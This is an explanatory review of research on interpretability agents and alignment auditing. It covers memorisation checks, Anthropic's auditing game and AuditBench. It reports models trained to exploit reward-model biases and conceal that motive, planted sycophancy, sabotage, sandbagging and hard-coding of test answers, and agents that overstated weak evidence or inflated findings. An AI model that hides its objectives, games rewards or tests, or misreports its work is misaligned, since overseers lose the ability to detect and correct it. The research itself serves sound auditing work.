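Re-running an agent's work can expose such errors. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that re-runs agents' work. In one attempt to replicate the IOI analysis, a research agent said its evidence "strongly supports" its conclusion, although its circuit's measured performance was -4.2 per cent.

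### Reciting a circuit from memory

The published analyses are also likely to be in the training data of the models that run the agents. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it experimental results or web access. It named the 2022 paper and listed heads by number. It placed at least 16 of the 18 heads in the evaluation in the correct group, including all the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads. It also wrongly added two heads to the duplicate-token group.

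This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never said during the analyses that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations also didn't use the paper's vocabulary, with exceptions such as a one-shot explanation of head 9.9 that used the term "name mover". Claude's explanations didn't match the published ones perfectly even though it had effectively seen the answers, so an imperfect score is not evidence that a model is working from the experiments alone.

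GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, but less accurately. This could matter because the agent's summary for head 9.9 begins with the head's layer and number. If the judge sees them, it could match the explanation to the right group by recalling which heads belong there.

A model can also make a good guess about a circuit it doesn't remember. Claude said it didn't know the entity-tracking circuit, but its rough outline of the mechanism was broadly consistent with the published one. It suggested that early heads link each object to its box, middle layers store the links, and late heads retrieve the object. Because there are only a few well-studied tasks, with a few plausible roles in each, a model can guess much of a circuit. Compiled circuits reduce the risk of memorisation, but Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the risk remains for naturally trained ones.

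### Mixing the results with noise

To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before either system saw them. They shuffled the numbers from each tool, for example by randomly reassigning the logit lens's probabilities to different words, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original result} + \alpha\cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

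The results are intact at α = 0 and pure noise at α = 1. Each system analyzed the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small three times at α = 0 and three times at each of six values from 0.5 to 1. Accuracy barely changed below α = 0.7 but fell substantially above it. If the systems were simply reciting the published roles, accuracy should have stayed about the same at every value.

The fall makes pure recitation unlikely, but the flat part is ambiguous because a lot of information survives the mixing. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the shuffle moves this 0.9 to an unrelated word. At α = 0.7, "Mary" still has about 0.27 and the unrelated word has 0.63. If each prompt gets its own shuffle, the unrelated word will change from prompt to prompt, while the recipient's name will keep appearing near the top. A model could then work out what the head does by comparing ten prompts,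 or it could recognise the task and fill in the rest from memory.

The fall above 0.7 also doesn't rule out that memory played a part. The agent's instructions tell it to base its conclusions only on the experimental results, so it might follow bad results even if it knows the published answer. It could also use the results to choose between roles it remembers, and would then need both memory and evidence to do well. The experiment covers only one circuit, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement on the others came from guessing.

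Another check would be to renumber the heads within each layer, which doesn't affect what the model computes. If the agent's explanation of head 9.9 changed after the renumbering, the agent must have been using the number to recall the answer. The check wouldn't catch an agent that remembers the six roles and chooses the one that fits best.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model. The swap has two parts. A head's key and query weights (KQ) determine which positions it attends to, and its output and value weights (OV) determine what it writes into the residual stream. The researchers swap each kind separately and measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change. The distance between heads *h₁*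 and *h₂* is

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero if the swap changes nothing. They measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 prompts.

They then used these distances to score each way of grouping the heads. For a single head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The standard silhouette score is

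$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is close to 1 when the head is much nearer to its own group than to any other, and negative when it is nearer to another group. The table gives the average score of each grouping, with the score of the best run in brackets for the two systems.

| Circuit | Random | Expert | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | -0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | -0.08 (0.21) |
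| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | -0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | -0.18 | 0.16 | -0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | -0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | -0.24 | 0.17 | -0.13 (-0.09) | -0.09 (-0.08) |

Both systems scored better than random groupings, and the experts mostly scored better than both. The agent's average was higher than the one-shot system's on the two IOI circuits and lower on the other three. Most of these gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, so this measure doesn't distinguish the two systems either.

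The greater-than circuit is missing because the method covers only attention heads. Without the MLPs, that circuit has just one published group, and a silhouette score needs at least two groups.

The expert groupings got low scores too, from 0.02 to 0.21. Either the heads in a published group are less alike than their shared label implies, or the swap misses real similarities. The second explanation is plausible because heads in different layers receive different inputs. Two heads could do the same job but read from different directions in the residual stream, so swapping their weights would disrupt both. The measure could also make heads look alike when they aren't. If other heads compensate for a disrupted head, as the backup name movers do, the swap will have little effect whether or not the two heads do similar jobs.

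The main evidence that the measure works is that, across runs, groupings with higher silhouette scores usually matched the experts' analyses better, as measured by component assignment accuracy. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings) was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 Small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three other circuits. This argument is partly circular, because it relies on published analyses to validate a measure that was developed because those analyses aren't always reliable.

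The measure also scores only the grouping. An agent could put the three name movers together, describe them as punctuation detectors, and get the same score as one that described them correctly. An agent could also get the experts' score by reciting the published groups from memory. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs when there is no published answer. That might work for IOI in GPT-2 Small. For the same task in Pythia-160M, the silhouette score's correlation with the expert grouping was only 0.03, so choosing the highest-scoring run would have been little better than choosing at random, at least by the experts' standard.

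## Agents that investigate language models with planted behaviours

Haklay and colleagues told their agent which components to explain. Auditing agents receive a whole model instead, and researchers usually test them by planting behaviours in that model.

### A model that panders to its reward model

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues describe a game built around a planted behaviour. The behaviour relies on how developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second network, the reward model, learns to imitate human judgements of quality, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

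Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in three ways:

1. They trained it on machine-written documents claiming that reward models really have these 52 biases.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases.
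3. They trained it never to admit why it did so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. Without this step, the model readily said that it wanted a high score.

The remaining five biases served as a test, and the model exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the documents link them to high scores. Marks and colleagues therefore conclude that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

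### What the four human teams found

A red team trained the model without telling four blue teams of researchers the details, and the blue teams had to work out what was wrong with it. After an open investigation, each blue team was told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list all the other behaviours with the same cause.

Three teams had a sample of the training data as well as the model, and all three found the answer. The fourth team, which had no training data, did not. Only one team worked without the data, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

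Among other things, the teams asked the model to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the opening of a private note for the model to continue, it sometimes reminded itself not to mention reward models. The breakthrough came when they found the small part of the training data that described the biases. A team could then read the full list or ask the model to recite it.

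One researcher on the best-performing team found those documents in 90 minutes using SAE features. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active features until they found one that responded to training text about reward-model biases.

Marks and colleagues also searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, and this semantic search found the documents just as well. It needed nothing from inside the model, because both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems that misbehave. This weakens the initial impression that the first method extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

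The omelette is a better case for interpretability. An auditor who notices the chocolate and searches the training data for similar recipes will find only other recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe are about reward-model biases, and Marks and colleagues showed, by switching these features on and off, that they cause the model to add the chocolate. An auditor can use the features to trace the oddity to its cause without having to guess the cause in advance. However, Anthropic says the work doesn't settle whether interpretability is useful for audits in practice.

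### Replacing the teams with agents

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and vary in skill. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore had an agent play the game at Anthropic. Researchers can restart an agent from the same state as often as they like, so they can compare its success rates with and without a given tool.

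The investigator agent can talk to the subject model, search the training data, and use interpretability tools based on SAE features. Anthropic's transcript of one run shows the first two in detail. The agent could hold single-turn or longer conversations, set the system prompt, write the opening of the model's answer, or send raw text outside the chat format. It could search the training data by keyword or by meaning. It also kept notes in a memory file, since an investigation can run to hundreds of turns.

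According to the notes the agent saved at the start of that run, researchers had deliberately given the model alignment issues, the model's training had ended with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and the agent's task was to find the root cause and every behaviour that stemmed from it. The notes don't contain the answer, but knowing that a reward model was involved is a useful clue.

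### Two investigations

Bricken and colleagues describe a successful investigation in which an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommends bottled water too often, a hypothesis few auditors would think of. The agent confirmed this through ordinary questioning, but it still had to find out why a model would do this.

The longer transcript shows how an agent traces such oddities to their cause. The run lasted about 780 turns, and the agent didn't use any interpretability tools.

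| Turn | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 5–30 | Chatted with the model, then proposed that reward-model training had given it a commercial bias |
| 126 | Searched the training data and found a made-up study, "Thompson et al. Oxford 2024" |
| 132 | Dropped the first hypothesis and blamed training on fictional research |
| 288 | Found another made-up study, with at least 182 references to it in the data |
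| 606 | Used semantic search to find documents describing at least 25 more behaviours |
| 738 | Noticed the behaviours in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting |
| 779 | Blamed coordinated fabricated content "across multiple knowledge domains" |

The agent was right to abandon its first idea, and by turn 132 it was close to the truth. Over the next 650 turns, it listed more behaviours but its explanation got worse. A model that adds atomic numbers because it expects a reward for them will add them in any conversation, including one about beekeeping. But the agent reasoned that studies of reward models couldn't explain strange behaviour in conversations about beekeeping, so there had to be fabricated documents about beekeeping and many other subjects. In its final report, the agent mentioned the fictional studies of bias but not that the model was trying to please reward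 models.

The report lists 139 behaviours. At most 52 can match the planted ones, so at least 87 are repeats or mistakes. Bottled water appears twice, and the list includes filler such as "Multiple examples when one would suffice". Some entries, including invented scientists and a sewing stitch that doesn't exist, look like the ordinary errors of a small language model. The agent knew the model had been altered, and it seems to have counted everything odd as a planted behaviour.

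### Success rates and failures

A single agent won the game in 13 per cent of runs under what Bricken and colleagues call realistic conditions. They say it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. To counter this, they ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine the findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

Pooling attempts can help even if no agent gets better at investigating. If each attempt has a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 43 per cent of the time. With enough attempts, a success would be nearly certain, so the bottleneck is probably recognising the right answer among the wrong ones. This is a serious limitation for real audits, which have no answer key.

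Both figures may also be too high, because Bricken and colleagues developed the agent on the same game they used to test it. They took precautions against overfitting but warn that the results may be unrepresentative.

They found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. Both can lead an agent to the documents about reward-model biases, as they did for the human auditors. In the longer transcript, an agent reached those documents by search alone. The game is therefore better evidence that auditors need a way to find the relevant training data than that they need to look inside the model.

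Bricken and colleagues also built an evaluation agent and a red-teaming agent. The evaluation agent's tests for a named behaviour distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. The red-teaming agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding many conversations in parallel.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post pointed out that all three agents missed the same two behaviours, research sandbagging (deliberately doing research badly) and hard-coding the answers to test cases. The commenter found this worrying because these were among the more dangerous behaviours. The agents probably missed them because they appear only during particular kinds of work, so an agent has to set the model a research or programming task and judge the result to detect them. Bricken and colleagues also report that the evaluation agent failed mostly on subtle or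 rare behaviours.

The agents also struggled with things that people wouldn't, such as keeping track of a long investigation. A tool that helps an agent may therefore not help a human auditor, and vice versa.

Other researchers can now run the same kind of test. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released the datasets and a version of the model that exploits reward-model biases and hides that it does so. A later benchmark, AuditBench, has 56 models with planted behaviours.

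### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Auditors outside a company rarely have its training data. If they have two versions of a model, they can compare them instead, which researchers call model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used model diffing on models fine-tuned on a narrow topic. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset.

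They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the topic. At each of the first five token positions *j*, they took the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathrm{mean}\big(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_j - h^{\mathrm{base}}_j\big)$$

where *h*<sup>ft</sup> comes from the fine-tuned model and *h*<sup>base</sup> from the original. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles its new topic, this difference should carry little information about that topic.

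They interpret the difference in two main ways. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt of repeated words, so that the model's next word shows what the inserted vector represents. Steering adds it to the model's activations while the model answers 20 everyday requests.

In one case, researchers had trained a Qwen model only on sequences of numbers, chosen to give it a preference for cats. The words from Patchscope included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee". Their agent concluded that the fine-tuning had been about cats and pets, and its answer received the top grade.

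The agent ran on GPT-5. It received the Patchscope and logit-lens results and the steered answers, and could then send a limited number of prompts to both models to test its hypotheses. For comparison, black-box agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead. Another model graded each description from 1 to 5. Generally, a grade of 2 meant the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details.

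| Agent's evidence | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The percentages cover 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned from harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model.

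The first row is the most relevant to whether experiments help. An agent that couldn't send any prompts, and so wrote a one-shot explanation, did far better than a black-box agent that could send 50. Allowing the agent five prompts added 9 points. Most of the gain therefore came from the evidence that Minder and colleagues had prepared rather than from the agent's own tests. They also claim that the agent was over 30 times better at identifying specific details, but the exact multiple means little because it depends on the 1 per cent in the last row, which is less than one model out of 33.

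The agents were better at naming the topic of a model's fine-tuning than at finding what was wrong with the model. One Gemma model had learned false facts about baking cakes, but the agent said it had been fine-tuned on technical cooking instructions, and this description scored 3. An auditor with that description would know to test the model on cooking, but not which of its beliefs about baking were false.

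### Why the traces are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. Every training example is about the same topic, so the model can do better on all of them by representing that topic whatever the input. To test this, they found the direction in which the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original model's, and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the original's. All three models then did worse on the fine-tuning data. Two did better on ordinary text, as expected if they had overfit. The third, a Gemma model, did slightly worse on ordinary text, but so did its baselines, so that result is unclear.

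Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces a lot, even at one ordinary example for every ten narrow ones. With equal amounts of each, no agent got an average grade above 2. But the extra text also made it harder for some models to learn the false facts, especially a small Llama model, so the traces may be weaker partly because the planted behaviour is weaker.

Broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, left little or no readable trace. When Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the versions from before chat training, the agent found the narrow topic about as well as it had earlier, because the traces of the narrow fine-tuning masked those of chat training.

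### Comparing the outputs alone

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding differences between two models that don't need access to either model's internals. Both follow a fixed pipeline, so neither is an agent. They start from the two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users.

In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The pipeline then clusters similar differences, and a language model summarises each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". The other method passes the answers through a third model with an SAE, finds the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers, and turns those features into hypotheses.

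A judge model then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues separately measured frequency, the share of prompts on which the hypothesis applies, and accuracy, how often it picks the right model on those prompts. Earlier work had combined the two. The two methods scored similarly on both measures. The simpler method described differences in more general terms, while the SAE method tended to point to particular words or symbols.

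They didn't test activation differences, so their results don't show that simple baselines match methods like Minder's, as their title could suggest. The two studies have one kind of model in common, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained on risky financial advice. Both output-only methods detected the harmful advice, and the simple one also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, at 68 tokens instead of 496. The hypothesis about harmful advice was always right when it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 per cent of prompts. At that rate, a set of 20 prompts has about an even chance of containing no example. The black-box agents in Minder's comparison saw 20 answers and could send at most 50 prompts, so their poor results probably understate what someone could learn from outputs.

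However, both of Kempf's methods missed the planted behaviour in another model, a version of Gemma trained to assume silently that the user is a woman. They detected only side effects of the training, which made the model's answers shorter and sometimes broken. The model never put the assumption into words on the 1,000 prompts, few of which gave it any occasion to. More prompts on suitable subjects might reveal the assumption, and Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals plausibly would. Minder and colleagues didn't include this model, so it isn't known whether activation differences would expose the assumption.

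### How planted behaviours differ from unplanned ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones, for a different reason in each study. In the auditing game, the training data contains documents that describe the flaw, and Anthropic acknowledges that auditors can't expect a small part of a real model's training data to explain everything wrong with it. In Minder's models, the narrow training leaves a trace that wider training doesn't.

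Internal evidence was more useful in an unplanned case than in the 90-minute win. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The researchers used a method that describes a model's activations in words, and the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led them to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The cause was in the training data, as in the auditing game, but no document described the problem, so a search for text about misbehaving AI systems would have found nothing.

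Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than unplanned ones. Marks and colleagues trained their model to hide its motive, while many unplanned changes are easy to see. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one put tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.7 per cent for the older one. Nobody had documented the change, but it was not hidden. The worst case for an auditor would be an unplanned behaviour that the model conceals, and neither kind of study tests that directly.

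Another difference is that an agent in an auditing game usually knows that something is wrong. This can affect its report, as it did for the agent with 139 behaviours. An auditor of an ordinary model must be able to conclude that it found nothing, so a good test should include models without a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, though, so in that respect the test was easier than the auditing game.

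Published answers will also become a problem. Marks and colleagues described their game in March 2025, so the description may be in the training data of newer backbone models, as descriptions of the indirect-object circuit were in Claude Opus 4.1's.

Researchers don't need to plant a behaviour if they can score explanations another way. Anthropic's CHIVE pipeline samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a model flags the unexpected ones. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behaviour, editing the prompt and sampling again to see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers can use the results to score explanations, because a good explanation should help predict the effect of a new edit. Anthropic reports that no predictor with interpretability tools did better than one that saw only the transcript. This fits the auditing results above, where internal evidence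 helped most when the outputs contained few clues.

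## Which tools help an auditing agent: the AuditBench comparison

The auditing game used one model with one hidden objective, so it can't show whether a tool that helped there would help on other models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools by planting behaviours in 56 language models, giving the same agent different tools, and counting how often it found the behaviour.

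### Fourteen behaviours, planted in two ways

All 56 models start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or self-promotion, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. A third hard-codes the test answers when a programming problem is impossible, then presents the result as a complete solution.

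Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way.

Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, when asked, document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9 per cent. They therefore trained the models further not to admit it, using a milder method for half and a stronger method for the other half. The stronger method cut the rate to 1 or 2 per cent. The models still showed their behaviours more than the original Llama did. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of concealment give 56 models.

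The results below come from the fourth and latest version of the paper, which corrects an error in the training data. While checking 11,060 transcripts for side effects, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some models finished their answer and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger concealment training. In that training data, 11.2 per cent of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. They fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The overall results changed little. For instance, the agent without extra tools scored 35.5 per cent, down from about 37.

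### The agent and its ten guesses

The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. By default it can only chat with the subject model, by adding to the system prompt, sending messages and continuing a conversation. Its instructions are to keep several hypotheses active and to compare a suspected trigger with a near miss and a neutral prompt. It records each suspected behaviour in a separate file with quotations as evidence.

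The agent works until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting what the tools return. It then has to narrow its guesses to at most ten. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the guesses with the true behaviour, and the run succeeds if any of them matches. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set.

This success rule is strict about vague guesses such as "the model is biased", which the judge should reject, but lenient about wrong ones. Nine wrong guesses carry no penalty, and the agent's instructions encourage it to submit close to the limit. A success therefore means that the right answer was on the list, and a real auditor would still have to pick it out. The agent also knows that the model has a planted behaviour, as in the 2025 auditing game.

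The rule could also become too easy over time. An agent that had seen the published list of 14 behaviours could score 71 per cent by copying ten of them at random as its guesses. Haiku 4.5 is older than the benchmark, but newer backbones may have the list in their training data. A useful baseline would be an agent that writes ten guesses without talking to the model. It would probably get some right, because flattery and excessive agreement are common faults of chatbots.

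### White-box tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools, each added to the agent's ability to chat.

Two of the tools use steering. For each message it sends, the agent gets a normal answer and an answer from the same model with a vector added to its activations at layer 40. One tool uses an honesty vector, built from a single pair of conversations that differ only in whether the assistant's last reply is honest or dishonest. The other tool's vector comes from pairs of answer openings, each with one that tends to draw out a confession and one that is ordinary.

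The SAE tool runs the subject model on 50 general questions about its goals and behaviour, and lists the most active features at each token. Because the raw list is too long and noisy to use, another copy of Haiku 4.5 removes features about punctuation and formatting, then drops every token whose remaining features have no common theme. The autoencoder was trained on the original Llama, so it may have no feature for something introduced only when the hidden behaviour was trained in.

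The logit lens tool uses the same 50 questions. It shows what the model would have predicted at layer 50, but only at tokens where this differs greatly from the final prediction. This is meant to reveal words that the model suppresses in its last layers.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested one on models trained to keep a secret. A single prompt to the oracle did better than the white-box methods in an earlier study, which had given its auditing agents several such tools. The oracle also recognised that a model had been trained on risky financial advice, using the model's activations on a harmless prompt. In AuditBench, the oracle gives five descriptions of the activations at each token of the 50 questions, and the agent reads them.

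The agent therefore can't control how three of the five tools are used. It can't run the SAE on its own conversations or ask the oracle follow-up questions. It receives a fixed report, much like the evidence for a one-shot explanation, and has to do its own testing by chatting with the model. AuditBench shows whether such reports help an agent, but not what an agent could do if it chose where to look inside the model.

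### Black-box tools

Three black-box tools change how the agent gets text from the subject model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of an answer and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes a message as if it were the user. With text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. Human auditors had used similar techniques in the auditing game.

Each of the three also has a scaffolded version, in which another copy of Haiku 4.5 writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for the tool, following the agent's hint if there is one. The tool runs them all and returns each prompt with the model's reply.

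The last black-box tool is Petri, a separate auditing agent from Anthropic that turns short written scenarios into long conversations with the subject model. Petri ran in advance on 106 standard scenarios. The agent using this tool could read summaries of the 50 conversations a judge rated most concerning or bizarre, and open any in full.

### Success rates by tool

The table gives the average success rate over all 56 models. The agent could chat with the model in every case.

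| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The three sampling tools made a large difference when a second model wrote the prompts in bulk, but none when the agent had to write its own. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the techniques are valuable but that agents need help using them.

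Some of the gain probably comes from the amount of evidence. Tool outputs don't count toward the 25,000-token limit, so an agent can get 100 replies with one short request, whereas by itself it would have to write 100 messages. The model that writes the scaffolded prompts also gets a small clue. Its instructions link the planted behaviour to general worries about AI safety and alignment, while the agent's instructions describe it only as concerning or misaligned. An agent with a much larger token limit and the same clue would be a fairer comparison.

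Petri's summaries lowered the average, but they helped the agent find some behaviours while making others harder to find. The agent identified the model that gives in to users even when they are wrong in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. It identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model an opportunity for sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours, so this is a weak test of what Petri could do with scenarios written for those behaviours.

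### How the training changes the result

Success rates differed widely between the four groups of models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, and in 22.2 per cent on conversation-trained models with the stronger training.

| How the behaviour was planted | Concealment training | Effect of white-box tools, in points |
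|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 |
| Example conversations | Milder | Less than 1 |
| Documents | Stronger | -3.5 |
| Example conversations | Stronger | -3.8 |

The last column compares the average for the five white-box tools with chat alone. The first row shows a gain from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Over all four groups, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly.

This average somewhat understates the gains from the better tools because it includes honesty steering, which scored 11 points below chat alone on the easiest group. Since the average gain across all five tools on that group was still 6.7 points, the other four must have averaged a gain of about 11 points. Over all 56 models, the same calculation gives them an average gain of about 3 points. Most of this presumably came from activation oracles and the confession-based steering vector, which Sheshadri and colleagues name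 as the strongest white-box tools. They found little benefit from the logit lens or SAE features on any group.

The scaffolded tools' performance also depends on how the model was trained. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6 per cent on document-trained models with the milder concealment training and 82.6 per cent with the stronger one. Its overall average was 58.0 per cent, so it can't have scored much above 31 per cent on the conversation-trained models. A model that learned from documents about PRISM-4 tends to write something similar when continuing raw text, so the tool recovers part of the training data. Conversation-trained models have no such documents to reproduce.

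On the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat alone. Someone who tested tools only on the easiest group would have recommended several that are useless or harmful on the hardest.

The losses in the last two rows of the table are surprising. White-box tools lost their advantage as the models became better at hiding, even though the concealment training taught the models to resist questioning but did not penalise traces in their activations. One possible reason is that Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted the tools' settings on 12 models, all with the milder concealment training, so the settings may not suit the others. Another is that the agent still has to confirm a suspicion by chatting with the model, which gets harder when the model is more guarded. Either way, the result counts against these particular tools more than against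 looking inside a model.

### Finding a model that opposes AI regulation

One planted behaviour is scepticism toward AI regulation, which the model expresses when a conversation turns to specific laws. An agent that asks general questions has no reason to bring up legislation. Using chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained version with the milder concealment training.

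| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

The SAE report listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, although none of the 50 questions was about policy. These features indicated a topic but didn't show that the model opposed regulation. The agent used the topic to ask about AI policy, and after more probing it found that the model was biased against regulation of AI in particular.

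This is a good example of what an internal tool can add, because the evidence came from activations on questions unrelated to the behaviour. But the auditor may not have needed one, since two black-box tools did at least as well. The model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to adjust the tools, so the success rates may be higher than on a new model.

Scaffolded user sampling helped the agent audit the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, while the white-box tools didn't help at all. When the subject model had to write the user's messages, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to pose as staff from several AI companies, and it saw that the model flattered only those from Anthropic. The agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the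 milder concealment training.

### Why useful evidence may not help the agent

Running the whole agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with two cheaper tests that don't involve an investigation. In one, Haiku 4.5 reads a tool's output in a single prompt and writes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In the other, a judge that knows the behaviour decides whether each piece of output would point an auditor toward it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

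In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version found them in only about 15 per cent of runs. Agents also used prefilling badly, often writing an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway.

The gap may be partly due to the agent's instructions, since the agent is instructed not to spend turns on a tool "just because it exists". The quick tests also differ from the agent's situation. The text completion test collects 50 samples automatically, whereas an agent has to request them one by one, so part of the gap comes from how much output the tool had a chance to produce.

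A tool can also distract the agent from better work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the subject model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Honesty steering was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The steered and normal answers were bound to differ, but the agent treated the difference as a clue and followed a false lead.

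The last reason is that the agent may see the evidence but fail to form the right hypothesis. For the model that hard-codes test answers, the SAE report included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. But the agents asked ordinary questions about puzzles and code, and never tested the model on an impossible problem. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Agents mistook this for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

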